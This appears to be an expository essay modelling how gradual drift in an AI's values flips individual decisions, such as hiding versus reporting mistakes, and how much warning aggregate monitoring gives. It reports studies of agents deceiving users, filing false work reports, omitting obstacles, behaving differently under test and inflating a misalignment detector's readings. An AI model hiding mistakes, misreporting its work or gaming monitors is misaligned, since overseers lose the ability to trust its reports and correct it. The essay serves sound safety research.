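# How varied decision thresholds turn an AI's abrupt choice flips into gradual change in overall behavior

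## How a slow change in values flips single decisions

An AI system that acts on people's behalf chooses between options based on how heavily it weighs one consideration against another, such as speed against accuracy, or finishing a task against giving an honest account of how it went. These weightings can change after developers first train the system, through further training or through what the system stores in memory as it works. A small change leaves most choices as they were. For any particular choice, though, there may come a point where one more small change reverses it. The reversal is complete because the system must take one of two options.

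An AI's behavior could stay normal for a long time and then change abruptly, which seems to make the change in its values hard to catch early. One reply in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing serious harm, is that an AI faces many kinds of situations, and its choices flip at different points in each. A few choices flip early and others later, so the overall share of changed choices rises gradually. According to this argument, the gradual rise gives people time to notice the problem and correct it.

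### Reporting a mistake or hiding it

Suppose an assistant has made a mistake partway through a task. It can report the mistake, which will delay the task or sink it, or it can hide the mistake and finish. Write c for what reporting would cost the task and h for the weight of the dishonesty in hiding, both on the same arbitrary scale. The *value weight*, w, is how much one consideration counts against another in the assistant's choices; here it is how much finishing the task counts against being honest. The assistant hides the mistake when

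w × c > h.

Each *decision situation*, meaning one kind of case in which the AI must choose between options, has its own c and h. Dividing through by c gives the *threshold* of situation i, the value weight at which the preferred option changes:

t_i = h_i / c_i.

*Drift* is a slow change in value weights after training or deployment has begun. When drift moves w past a threshold, the decision *flips*, meaning the assistant now takes the other option in the same situation. The *aggregate rate* is the share of all the assistant's decisions in which it takes the option observers are watching for, in this case hiding. Five invented situations illustrate how drift flips decisions and changes the aggregate rate as w rises from 0.4 to 2.4.

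| The mistake | h | c | Threshold | w = 0.4 | w = 0.8 | w = 1.2 | w = 1.6 | w = 2.0 | w = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped proofreading an internal memo | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | report | hide | hide | hide | hide | hide |
| Handed over code without running one test | 6 | 8 | 0.75 | report | hide | hide | hide | hide | hide |
| Counted some records twice in a monthly figure | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | report | report | report | hide | hide | hide |
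| Overwrote a colleague's file | 9 | 5 | 1.8 | report | report | report | report | hide | hide |
| Entered a wrong drug dose in a patient's chart | 18 | 8 | 2.25 | report | report | report | report | report | hide |
| **Aggregate rate of hiding** | | | | 0% | 40% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |

Each decision flips exactly once. As w rises, w × c grows while h stays fixed, so a decision that has switched to hiding does not switch back. The aggregate rate, however, takes the whole drift to rise from 0 to 100%. It rises in jumps of 20 points or more because there are only five situations, all equally common; with thousands, each flip would barely change the rate. The jumps are also uneven because two of the thresholds are close together. The shape of the rise therefore depends on the *threshold distribution*, which is how the thresholds of all the situations an AI meets are spread over possible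 weights. If all five thresholds had fallen between 0.4 and 0.8, the rate would have gone from 0 to 100% in a single step. Such *clustering* occurs when thresholds are so close together that most decisions flip within a short stretch of drift.

An assistant won't necessarily start with trivial deceptions and work its way up to serious ones. Concealing the unrun test is a worse lie than concealing the double count, by 6 to 3, but that decision flips first because admitting the truth would set the task back four times as much. Each threshold depends on the ratio between how bad the lie is and how much honesty would set back the task.

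A decision's *margin* is how far it is from flipping under the present weights. In this example, the margin is t_i − w. At w = 0.4, the memo has a margin of 0.1 and the patient's chart has a margin of 1.85. Margins shrink steadily as w rises, but someone who looks only at the assistant's choices cannot see this.

The same arithmetic applies in reinforcement learning, the method of training a system by rewarding what it does. Wu, Kang and Yin (2026), in *IncentRL*, study what happens when a designer adds a weighted penalty to the reward. In their simplest case, one action earns a reward of 1 and incurs a penalty of log 4, while the other has no reward or penalty. The better action switches when the penalty's weight reaches 1 / log 4, or about 0.72, and the reward the system collects drops from 1 to 0 at that point. They also prove that if the largest total effect the penalty could have is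 smaller than the narrowest gap between the best action and the runner-up in any state, then the best action stays the same in every state. This means that when values drift, the weight can change for a while at first without changing behavior.

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, shows that a small change in reward changes the value of each available action only slightly, but can abruptly change which action ranks highest when the top actions are nearly tied. Xu also shows that the jump disappears if training also rewards some randomness in choice, though this makes behavior more random.

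That qualification matters because language models do not choose like the assistant in the table. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) predicts a model's choices by estimating its values, how precisely its choices follow them, how strongly it tends to repeat its previous action, and how often it makes choices unrelated to its values or its previous action. For a real model, a flip is a change in which option is more likely. Near the threshold, the assistant will sometimes report and sometimes hide, so a single observed choice is weak evidence of which side of the threshold it is on.

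### Whether real agents face this choice

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of a sample of 435 reports that coding agents had written for developers in real use. Among 339 claims that agents took back after users challenged them, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, the agent passed 225 tests, sent its changes to the wrong place and reported "Done." The agent may simply have been mistaken, since hiding a mistake requires some awareness of it. The figures show how often reports were bad, but not how many of the bad reports came from anything like a choice.

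The execution logs in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) are harder to explain as honest error. They contain entries such as "Dose found: None", followed by a confident answer that no valid source supports. In *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*, The Business Times (2026) quoted OpenAI's head of safety systems saying that GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short partly in how it told users about its work. OpenAI did release the model's successors. According to OpenAI's own safety document, as summarized in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they are more likely than an earlier model to leave known obstacles out of their reports.

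The best evidence that thresholds differ comes from *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 1,532 tasks in 28 professional settings, made sure that each agent had the relevant facts, and ran every task twice, once plainly and once with a pressure, an incentive, an opportunity or a conflict of goals that favored deception. In the example's terms, an incentive to finish raises c, which lowers the threshold and leaves w unchanged. On long tasks, the rate of deception for GPT 5.6-Sol rose from 1.5% to 47.81%. The added inducement may have flipped some decisions and left others unchanged, or it may have made many of them random; an average rate cannot distinguish the two. For Grok 4.5, on the same family of tasks, the rate rose from 3.09% to 99.64%, so the inducement flipped almost all of its decisions.

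The task alone doesn't determine the threshold either. Under inducement, DeepSeek V4-Pro deceived in 80.63% of tool-use tasks and 21.86% of coding tasks, while Claude Sonnet 5 deceived less in tool-use tasks (36.21%) than in coding tasks (68.10%). Stronger inducement also doesn't always increase deception. When Xu and colleagues raised the number of inducements on Claude Opus 5 from one to four, deception fell from 58.7% to 19.3% and outright refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. The rule that each decision flips once holds for two options and a fixed h. If the model can also decline, or if the temptation is so blatant that the model treats the request differently, a stronger push can produce less deception.

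All of this varies the situation and keeps the model fixed. A benchmark run this way cannot show how the model would cross its decision thresholds if its values drifted while the situation stayed the same.

### Why weights might drift

*Value drift* is an old idea that people's experiences and surroundings change what they care about. The forum LessWrong's short entry on the term extends it to AI systems that come to interpret their goals differently as they learn. In current agents, the plainest way this can happen is through memory. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent that keeps summarizing its own notes can turn a user's mild preference into a strong one. After a few summaries, a stored remark that somebody dislikes interruptions could become something close to a rule against raising problems, and w would have gone up without any retraining. *Memory-Induced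 Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a related effect by giving agents biased memories and checking which tool-call settings flipped from sound values to worse ones. Every model tested was susceptible, and neutral memories did far less damage.

Those experiments show that stored material can change an agent's choices, but they do not show gradual drift over a long period. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes such drift over hundreds or thousands of interactions, with nothing detectably wrong at any one step. It cites marked divergence after roughly 1,000 interactions, but that figure comes from simulations, and the survey treats it as an order-of-magnitude estimate at best.

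In November 2025, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal set out a more general case for expecting drift, the Alignment Drift Hypothesis. They call an AI system *aligned* when it conforms to the specification its developers wrote. The hypothesis is that an initially aligned system will usually become misaligned if people modify it enough times, even when each round of modification favors versions that look aligned on some fixed and imperfect set of measures.

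A warm pot in a cold room is in an unusual state, and random motion will undo it. Alignment to a specification is also an unusual state, so by analogy, haphazard changes to a system's weights or memory should tend to degrade it. Developers can counter this by selecting against misalignment, but Clymer and colleagues suspect that any fixed test eventually stops working. Something similar already happens when a language model trains for too long against an unchanging reward model and starts producing words such as "wedding" because they score well. On this view, drift acts like a faint, constant reward for misalignment, and given enough time it leads to misalignment that the tests miss.

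They raise an obvious objection themselves. Misalignment that escapes every test is also a very particular state, so why would a system end up in it? They answer with a counting argument that far more goals may be compatible with looking aligned than with being aligned. As far as they knew, nobody had tested this.

Their simulations gave mixed results. In a population of 10,000 simulated agents, alignment declined only with the logarithm of the number of selection steps, because selection removed the agents that drifted quickly and left the slow ones. When fewer agents drifted slowly to begin with, misalignment had more time to build up and become undetectable. A small experiment with real models was also inconclusive. Llama-70B hardly drifted under *fine-tuning* (further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples), while GPT-4o-mini became more misaligned and then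 less so, which the hypothesis does not predict. They also point to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose written reasoning looked mostly benign even though its developers did not train it to be harmless or honest. They conclude that the hypothesis is "probably false" for current language-model agents, though it may be more likely to hold for more capable ones.

So the hypothesis is a weak reason to expect drift toward misalignment as a general law. The threshold argument depends only on some value weight changing slowly, whatever the cause. The change has to be slow because a round of fine-tuning that moved w from 0.4 to 2.4 overnight would cross all five thresholds in the table before anyone saw the first flip.

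### Smoothness and warning

The hopeful argument contains two claims. The smoothness claim is that the aggregate rate changes gradually as values drift, which follows almost arithmetically once the thresholds are well spread. The warning claim is that this gradual change gives people usable notice. Arithmetic about thresholds can't establish the warning claim, because it also requires that people see the early flips, that the flips come soon enough to leave time for a correction, and that they bear on the decisions that matter.

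Early writing on AI risk often assumed that catastrophe would come without meaningful warning. The forum post *preparing for a warning shot* argues that this assumption now looks weaker, which is some reason for optimism. But the post also predicts that some warnings will be ambiguous, and a slight rise in the aggregate rate would be a highly ambiguous one.

The flips are especially hard to see in the report-or-hide case, because each one is something the assistant didn't tell anybody. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the agents' reports and the records of the work, and asked it to find unfaithful claims, it caught 59.71% of them. A purpose-built detector caught 86.98%. Those rates are respectable for checking one report, but drift is harder to spot. If more than a third of reports already contain an unfaithful claim, a rise of a few points is easy to attribute to harder tasks or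 a different mix of users. The detector may also get worse. In one of Clymer and colleagues' toy models, training against a misalignment detector gradually taught the system to inflate the detector's readings, so alignment could fall by half while the reading stayed at 100%. Adding a penalty for distorting the detector prevented the collapse.

The table doesn't show whether the flips come soon enough, because its columns are values of w and would be the same whether the drift took two years or a weekend. *Lead time* is the time between the first detectable rise in the aggregate rate and the level or event that does serious harm. It depends as much on the speed of drift as on the spread of the thresholds.

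An unreported slip in a memo is evidence about how the assistant will handle a patient's chart only if the same w governs both. An assistant that weighs clinical work separately could grow careless about memos for years and stay scrupulous about doses, or the reverse. Even with a single shared weight, the smaller flips give warning only if the dangerous decision flips after them. In the table, it flips fifth. But if reporting the wrong dose set the task back by 40 instead of 8, because an entire ward's schedule depended on it, the threshold would drop from 2.25 to 0.45, below the memo's, and the first noticeable flip would be the one that harms the patient.

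## How averaging over thresholds works and how much warning it gives

Because the assistant hides its mistake wherever the threshold lies below w, the aggregate rate is simply the share of thresholds below w. Statisticians call this share, as a function of w, the *cumulative distribution* of the thresholds and write it F(w):

aggregate rate at w = F(w).

In the table of five mistakes, F(1.2) is 40% because two of the five thresholds, 0.5 and 0.75, lie below 1.2. If some situations come up more often than others, each threshold is weighted by how often its situation occurs. A mistake that happens a thousand times a day therefore changes the rate far more than a rare one, however serious the rare one is.

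Now let w rise by a small amount. The decisions that flip are the ones whose thresholds lie in the short stretch that w has just crossed, so the number of flips depends on how crowded that stretch is. This crowding is the *density* of thresholds, f(w), and it equals the slope of F at w. If w drifts at speed v, the aggregate rate climbs by

f(w) × v

per unit of time. A sudden rise can come from crowded thresholds or from fast drift, and a chart of the aggregate rate looks the same either way. The density at the present weight is also the density of decisions with almost no margin left, which researchers can estimate in real language models by making small changes and counting flips.

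F has no jumps as long as no single weight is the threshold for a noticeable share of decisions. Even thresholds that all lie between 0.99 and 1.01 can meet this condition, and F then rises smoothly from 0 to 100% over 0.02 units of drift.

### From weights to weeks

Calculating a lead time from F(w) requires an assumption about its shape. The logistic curve is convenient because it is easy to invert. Its density is bell-shaped, with somewhat heavier tails than the normal curve. Its two parameters are a center m, with half the thresholds on each side, and a spread s.

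F(w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w − m)/s))

Solving for w gives the weight at which the aggregate rate reaches p:

w = m + s × logit p, where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The logit is just another scale for rates. It is 0 at 50%, about −2.2 at 10% and about −4.6 at 1%. Moving from rate p1 to rate p2 takes a change in weight of s × (logit p2 − logit p1), and at a steady drift speed v that change takes

lead time = (s / v) × (logit p2 − logit p1).

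The center has dropped out. It determines when the rise happens and has no effect on how long the rise lasts.

Suppose w starts at 0.4 and drifts upward by 0.01 a week, and the thresholds center on 1.0.

| Spread s | Rate passes 1% | Rate passes 10% | Rate passes 50% | Rate passes 90% | Lead from 1% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | week 14 | week 38 | week 60 | week 82 | 46 weeks |
| 0.03 | week 46 | week 53 | week 60 | week 67 | 14 weeks |
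| 0.005 | week 57.7 | week 58.9 | week 60 | week 61.1 | 2.3 weeks |

All three curves are smooth, but a smooth curve doesn't always give enough warning. With a spread of 0.1, a team that notices the problem when the assistant hides 1% of its mistakes has most of a year before the assistant hides half of them. With a spread of 0.005, the team sees practically nothing for 57 weeks and then has a little over two weeks to act, which may not be enough.

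Setting serious harm at 50% gives a generous estimate of the warning time. If harm is serious at 10%, the lead from 1% drops to 24 weeks for the widest spread and about eight days for the narrowest. The spread s and the drift rate v enter the formula only as the ratio s/v, so a spread of 0.1 also gives just 2.3 weeks between 1% and 50% if the weight drifts by 0.2 a week.

A team could in principle estimate s/v from the observed aggregate rate, without knowing w, m, s or v separately. With logistic thresholds and steady drift, the logit of the aggregate rate rises in a straight line over time, so two accurate readings are enough to determine the line. If the rate is 1% in week 14 and 2% in week 21, s/v is about 10 weeks and the rate will reach 50% around week 60.

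However, the forecast is only as accurate as the assumed shape of the threshold distribution. If 2% of the thresholds lie close to 0.5 and the rest cluster around 1.0 with a spread of 0.005, the rate reaches 2% around week 10, stays there for more than 40 weeks and then rises sharply around week 60. The lead time, as defined, is long, but a team that had seen a flat rate for most of a year would probably have concluded that the problem had settled.

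The lead-time formula doesn't cover a single dangerous decision, such as the wrong dose in the patient's chart, which may flip early. If its threshold is a random draw from the same distribution, it has a 1% chance of flipping before the rate reaches 1%. With 100 dangerous kinds of decision, each with an independently drawn threshold, the chance that at least one flips by then is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. These chances don't depend on the spread of the thresholds or the speed of the drift, so slower drift helps only by giving the team more time to catch the rise before it reaches 1%.

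### The earliest flip

An AI that meets more kinds of situations has more chances of an early flip, which sounds like good news for warning. Among N situations, about N × F(w) thresholds lie below w. The lowest threshold should therefore be near the weight at which this number equals 1, meaning F(w) = 1/N. For logistic thresholds and large N, that weight is very nearly

m − s × ln N.

The lowest threshold varies randomly around this point by roughly 1.3 × s, whatever N is. Because the shift grows with the logarithm of N, each tenfold increase in the number of situations moves the earliest flip only another 2.3 × s below the center.

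Other distribution shapes give less warning. For normally distributed thresholds, the distance from the center to the earliest flip grows roughly with the square root of ln N. If the thresholds have a hard lower limit, the earliest flip cannot come before that limit, and beyond a certain point extra situations add no more warning. The next table shows the time from the earliest flip to the 50% mark for three shapes when the weight drifts by 0.01 a week. All three have the same standard deviation as the logistic curve with s = 0.005.

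| Shape of the threshold distribution | 100 situations | 1,000 situations | 1,000,000 situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 2.3 weeks | 3.5 weeks | 6.9 weeks |
| Normal | 2.1 weeks | 2.8 weeks | 4.3 weeks |
| Flat between two limits | 1.5 weeks | 1.6 weeks | 1.6 weeks |

The shape of the distribution makes little difference with 100 situations, but with a million, the logistic curve gives more than four times as much warning as the flat one. So the amount of warning depends heavily on the extreme low end of the distribution, where people have the least data.

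The logistic curve can't be right for the lowest thresholds. With a center of 1.0 and a spread of 0.1, it puts about one threshold in 22,000 below zero, but in the report-or-hide example no threshold can be negative, because neither h nor c is. The curve also implies that about one decision in 400 has already flipped at the starting weight of 0.4, so an observer would have to notice a rise above a background rate of about 0.25%.

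The choice of tail matters with real models too. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each of many prompts was to draw a harmful answer from a Claude model. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they predicted the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The prediction was too low 72% of the time when they fitted a normal curve to the whole sample, on a transformed scale, and 34% of the time when they fitted a line to only the ten most dangerous prompts. The model's weights stayed fixed, so these prompts differ from thresholds under drift. But the statistical problem is the same, because in both cases a curve that fits typical cases well can badly understate how early or how severe the extreme ones are.

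### How many decisions people have to check

An early flip gives no warning unless somebody sees it. If a share p of decisions has flipped, the chance that n randomly chosen checks all miss is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when n is about

3 / p,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one flip, a team has to check about 300 decisions at a rate of 1% and about 3,000 at a rate of 0.1%. The same arithmetic limits what a clean record can show: after n checks without a single flip, the team can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/n. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a service for estimating how many records meet some criterion, uses the 90% version of this limit, 2.3/n. It also gives a sense of how quickly larger samples settle the matter. At a true rate of 1%, a sample of 1,000 comes up empty only about once in 23,000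 tries.

These figures hold only if the checker recognizes every flip. GPT-6 Astra caught about 60% of the unfaithful claims in the test by Yang and colleagues. At that rate, the number required rises from 3/p to 5/p.

When thresholds are clustered, the rise in flips is shorter and a team makes fewer checks during it. With a threshold spread (s) of 0.005 and a drift (v) of 0.01 a week, a team that checks 30 decisions a week reaches a 95% chance of having seen a flip about 0.8 weeks before the 50% mark. With 300 checks a week it gets there about 2.0 weeks before, and with 3,000 about 3.1 weeks before. In general, a tenfold increase in checking adds about 2.3 × s/v to the lead time, so more checking helps most when drift is slow and thresholds are widely spread. It helps least when drift is fast and thresholds are clustered, which is when people would most need the extra warning.

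A single flip is also much easier to detect than a rise in an existing rate. One confirmed case is enough to show a change if the assistant never hid anything before, but if it already hides some mistakes, the team has to compare two rates. By the standard calculation, an 80% chance of telling 1% from 2%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, takes about 2,300 checks before the change and as many after it. For reports like those of the coding agents, where 37% already contained an unfaithful claim, detecting a rise to 40% would take about 4,100 checks each time. A three-point rise from zero would show up in about 100 checks.

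Developers can work at a larger scale than this. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with earlier OpenAI models, removed the last response and had a new model write a replacement. For GPT-5.4, they also calculated the lowest rate a new kind of misbehavior could have in live traffic and still be reliably detected. They required ten sightings, allowed for up to ten new kinds of misbehavior and accepted a 5% overall risk of missing one. With about 700,000 sampled responses, the lowest rate was 0.00286%, or about 1 in 35,000. At that rate, the sample would contain about 20 cases on average, compared with three under the 3/p rule. Requiring repeated sightings seems sensible before anyone raises an alarm, but it makes the required sample nearly seven times as large.

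Even 700,000 responses can miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million; the chance of seeing it is about one in ten. They suggest sampling more heavily where failures are likely, then correcting for the bias this introduces.

Their results also suggest that a rise could be hard to notice. In the typical category of misbehavior, rates varied more within one model's deployment than between models, although changes to the models' standing instructions make that comparison less reliable. A shift in what users ask for can also raise the aggregate rate without any drift in the model. Running a new model on the old conversations avoids part of this problem because the situations stay the same, but it works only if the rest of the setting is realistic. The simulation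 predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The real figure was 35.2, and most of the error came from differences between the simulated and real environments.

The 3/p rule requires a random sample of the decisions the AI actually makes, and ordinary safety tests don't provide one. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labeled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each traditional test as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, then 3,000 clean test results are weak evidence of how it behaves in real use.

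### Several values at once

So far, one number, w, has represented everything that drifts. A real assistant weighs honesty, cost, privacy and the user's wishes against one another, and any of these weights might change. With d values, the assistant has a list of d weights, and each situation is a list of d numbers that record how much better or worse option A is than option B on each value. The assistant multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and takes option A if the total is positive. Doubling every weight changes none of its choices, so only the proportions between the weights matter. The weights can be pictured as an arrow in d-dimensional space, which drift turns by some angle θ.

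If the situations point evenly in all directions, a turn of θ flips a share of

θ / π

of all decisions, with θ in radians. *Self-Directed Linear Classification* (2023) derives this from symmetry, and a drawing with two values shows why it is true. The situations lie around a circle, and a straight line through the middle, at right angles to the arrow, separates those that favor A from those that favor B. Turning the line by θ sweeps it across two opposite wedges, each of angle θ, out of a full circle of 2π. More values don't change the result, because the turn still takes place in a single plane, and evenly spread situations remain evenly spread in angle when projected onto that plane.

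A turn of 1.8 degrees therefore flips 1% of decisions, a turn of 18 degrees flips 10%, and a turn of 90 degrees flips 50%. At a steady turning speed, going from 1% to 50% takes 49 times as long as reaching 1%. The flips don't cluster at all, so this is about the most favorable case for the warning claim.

Yet the aggregate rate would not change. With evenly spread situations, the assistant chooses A in exactly half of them both before and after the turn, because the decisions that flip from A to B in one wedge are balanced by those that flip from B to A in the opposite wedge. *Gross flips* count every changed decision, while *net flips* measure only the change in the aggregate rate. Here gross flips are θ/π of all decisions, and net flips are zero. In the report-or-hide example the two were equal, because raising w could only push decisions toward hiding. When several values drift together,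 finding the gross flips requires giving the assistant the same situations before and after the drift and comparing its answers one by one.

Real situations won't be spread perfectly evenly, but if no group of them is over- or underrepresented by more than a factor of two, the flipped share lies between half of θ/π and twice θ/π. A standing preference for one option matters more. *Agnostic Proper Learning of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (2021) proves that when situations follow a normal distribution and only one of the two decision rules has such a preference, the rules disagree on at least θ/π of the situations. So if drift also gives a previously neutral assistant a standing preference, the flipped share can't fall below θ/π.

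A well-behaved assistant, however, starts with a strong leaning toward reporting its mistakes. If it hides 1% of them both before and after a small turn, most of its decisions are far from the boundary. For normally distributed situations, the turn then flips only about one-fifteenth of θ/π, the share it would flip in a neutral assistant. The number of flips to notice falls further as the starting point gets safer.

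A team that doesn't know the direction of drift has to watch more decisions. *Rates of Convergence in Active Learning* (Hanneke, 2011) reviews a measure that compares how many cases could change under at least one small revision of a decision rule with how many change under a single such revision. With evenly spread situations and d values, the ratio is on the order of √d. For an assistant with 100 values, a turn flips 1% of decisions, say, but those could come from anywhere within roughly a quarter of all decisions, depending on the turn's direction. To cover every possible direction, the team would have to watch that whole quarter, which is made up of the decisions with the smallest margins.

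Hanneke also considers a rule that doesn't fit the threshold model because it produces the monitored option only in a narrow band of situations. If the band covers 0.1% of situations, a revision that changes barely more than 0.1% of decisions can remove it and create a new, tiny band anywhere else. Past occurrences of the option would then be a poor guide to where it will occur next.

### Why strict choices jump and random ones don't

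The formulas above treat each decision as a switch. Xu's proofs in *The Policy Cliff* show how much rewards have to change to flip such a switch in a system that learns from them. An action's value is the total reward the system can expect after taking it, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ (gamma) per step. If the reward for every action changes by at most Δ, each action's value changes by at most Δ / (1 − γ). So if the best action's value exceeds the runner-up's by g, reward changes smaller than g × (1 − γ) / 2 cannot reverse their order.

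At an exact tie there is no such protection. Xu proves this by raising the value of one of two tied actions by a tiny amount, then working backward through the equation that links values to rewards to find a reward function that would produce the new values. The reward has to change by at most (1 + γ) times that amount, so an arbitrarily small change can make the system always take the raised action. Splitting the choice evenly among tied actions doesn't remove the jump. With two tied actions, half the probability moves at once, and with ten, 90% does.

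With the training bonus for randomness that removes the jump, behavior changes continuously, and Xu's proof limits how fast. If α (alpha) is the strength of the bonus, a reward change of Δ can shift the probabilities of its actions by at most

Δ / (2 × α × (1 − γ)).

A continuous change in behavior can still be steep. For a one-off decision (γ = 0) with α = 0.2, a reward change of 0.04 shifts the probabilities by at most 10 percentage points. For a long task with γ = 0.99, the limit for the same change is 1,000 points. Since no probability can shift by more than 100 points, the theorem no longer rules out a near-complete reversal, though the actual shift may be far smaller.

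For the assistant that can report or hide, this kind of randomness has a simple form. Its chance of hiding is

1 / (1 + e^(−(w × c − h)/α)).

Since the threshold t equals h/c, this is a logistic curve in w with center t and spread α/c. The greater the downside of reporting a mistake, the more sharply the decision switches. The curve has the same form as F(w) but describes one decision instead of thousands.

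### Telling randomness from spread

Because of that coincidence, the aggregate rate can't show whether gradual change comes from random choice or varied thresholds. If every situation has the same threshold, 1.0, and the assistant chooses randomly with c = 2 and α = 0.2, its chance of hiding follows a logistic curve with a spread of 0.1. If the assistant never chooses randomly but its thresholds follow a logistic distribution with center 1.0 and spread 0.1, the aggregate rate is identical at every w, with 1% in week 14 and 50% in week 60. Real systems presumably have some randomness and some variation in thresholds. If the two are independent, the variance of the aggregate curve is the sum of their variances, and no amount of aggregate data can separate them.

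When the aggregate rate is 1%, the random assistant hides 1% of its mistakes of every kind, including wrong doses. If it makes 10,000 dosing errors, it hides about 100 of them, so the harm has already begun when the early warning appears. The assistant with varied thresholds hides every mistake in 1% of situations and none in the rest, so it still reports a wrong dose if the threshold for hiding it is high. Small flips come before dangerous ones only if thresholds vary, because randomness produces an equally smooth curve without putting the flips in any order.

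Repeating the same situation distinguishes an assistant with varied thresholds from one that decides at random, and it takes few runs once someone has found a flip. If the team reruns the flagged situation ten times, the assistant with varied thresholds hides the mistake every time, while the random one has about a 90% chance of reporting it every time. Mapping a whole range of situations takes many more runs. Jones and colleagues did this for requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, sampling at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 prompts, or at least a million answers in total. Many prompts had a small chance of drawing out the harmful answer, often below 1%, while others had a much higher chance. Language models' behavior therefore varies both when the same situation is repeated and from one situation to another. Jones and colleagues also found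 that the overall risk could be high even when no single prompt was likely to succeed. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1-in-10,000 chance, at least one success is almost certain.

Repeated sampling can also reveal a shrinking margin before any decision has flipped. If the randomness is similar in two situations, and the assistant hides its mistake 30% of the time in one and 1% in the other, it is closer to its threshold in the first, though it is still more likely to report the mistake in both. Jones and colleagues tested whether such probabilities can forecast flips. They generated 100,000 sets of instructions for a model and asked it two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. A set of instructions counted as harmful if it made the bad answer more likely than the good one. Using only samples that contained no harmful sets, they predicted how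 often harmful sets would occur in the full collection. Their estimates were off by a factor of about 11 on average, while the normal-curve method was off by a factor of more than 12,000.

An error of that size is small enough to distinguish a one-in-a-thousand failure from a one-in-a-million failure, but it makes the estimate less useful for predicting dates. If s/v is 10 weeks, misjudging a small rate by a factor of 11 shifts the forecast date for any later level by 24 weeks. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest probability during deployment to measure how close a model is to misbehaving. Their tests varied the instructions and kept the model fixed, so they don't show how these probabilities change when the model's values drift.

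## What makes thresholds cluster

The worked example gives 46 weeks of warning because it assumes that thresholds are spread widely around 1.0, past choices don't influence later ones, and nothing changes except w. Real systems can violate all three assumptions. Training, an unknown factor common to many thresholds, feedback from earlier flips, or a shared condition for getting away with misconduct can compress flips that looked well spread into a few weeks or days. Even without clustering, the warning can fail if the most damaging decision flips early.

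### Training leaves a gap

Training by correction acts mostly on decisions that are close to going wrong, because those are where the assistant makes mistakes. Each correction moves a threshold further from the present w. Once the mistakes stop, the threshold stays roughly where it is. This leaves a gap just above the present w that contains no thresholds, so w can drift through the gap without flipping any decisions.

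Training shortens the warning if it raises only the low thresholds and stops once each has cleared some safe distance. A gap alone doesn't have this effect. If training raised every threshold in the example by 0.5, the aggregate rate would pass 1% in week 64 and 50% in week 110, still 46 weeks apart. If it doubled every margin, the warning would double too. But suppose training moves every threshold below 0.9, which is 27% of them in the original example, up to about 0.9 and leaves the rest alone. Then nothing flips for 50 weeks, 27% of decisions flip almost together, and the rate reaches 50% ten weeks later. The warning shrinks from 46 weeks to 10, and if harm is already serious at a 10% rate, there is almost no warning.

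Experiments on models' parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, provide evidence that trained models have such gaps. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved the parameters of four open models increasingly far in random directions and gave the altered models 80 harmful requests at each distance. Refusals held steady close to the original model, in a region the paper calls a "safety basin", and then collapsed in what looked like a single step. General ability instead declined gradually from the start.

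They counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so a model that produced gibberish would have been counted as unsafe. But they also checked the text, and it was still fluent where refusals had collapsed. A more serious limitation is that they sampled only 20 steps along each axis, so even a gradual rise would look like a jump if it happened between two steps.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, made random changes to models' weights and found basins, regions where test scores didn't change at all, for mathematics, coding, general knowledge and safety. In a model with half a billion parameters, test scores changed smoothly, and the basins became wider and more distinct as models grew. If value drift behaves like these random changes, larger models may go longer without a visible flip and then fail more abruptly.

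Random changes don't represent value drift well, though, because drift has a direction. When Chen and colleagues searched for the most damaging direction, every ability collapsed at the smallest distance they tried. Only ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples also destroyed the model's refusals, while fine-tuning on data similar to the original training data could move the model about as far as a random change before it became unsafe. *AsFT* (2025) similarly reports that a model can move a long way along the line between its aligned and unaligned versions and stay safe, but only a short way in harmful directions. A gap that is wide in random directions may therefore be narrow in the direction of drift.

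The best reply is that margins shrink before any choice flips, and people can measure them. Chen and colleagues found basins when they scored each answer as right or wrong, but a smooth curve when they used the probabilities the model gave to answers. A team that tracked those probabilities could see the assistant losing confidence in honest reporting during the 50 weeks when its choices stayed the same. However, Chen and colleagues argue that rounding probabilities to right or wrong doesn't fully explain a basin, since inside it the model often rewrote its sentences and still reached the correct answer. So it isn't clear how closely falling confidence tracks the distance to the basin's edge.

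Some decisions also remain near the boundary even in a well-trained model. Peng and colleagues found that slight parameter changes stopped many *jailbreaks* (requests worded to get around a model's refusals) from working. Those flips go in the safe direction, but they show that some kinds of request still fall in the gap.

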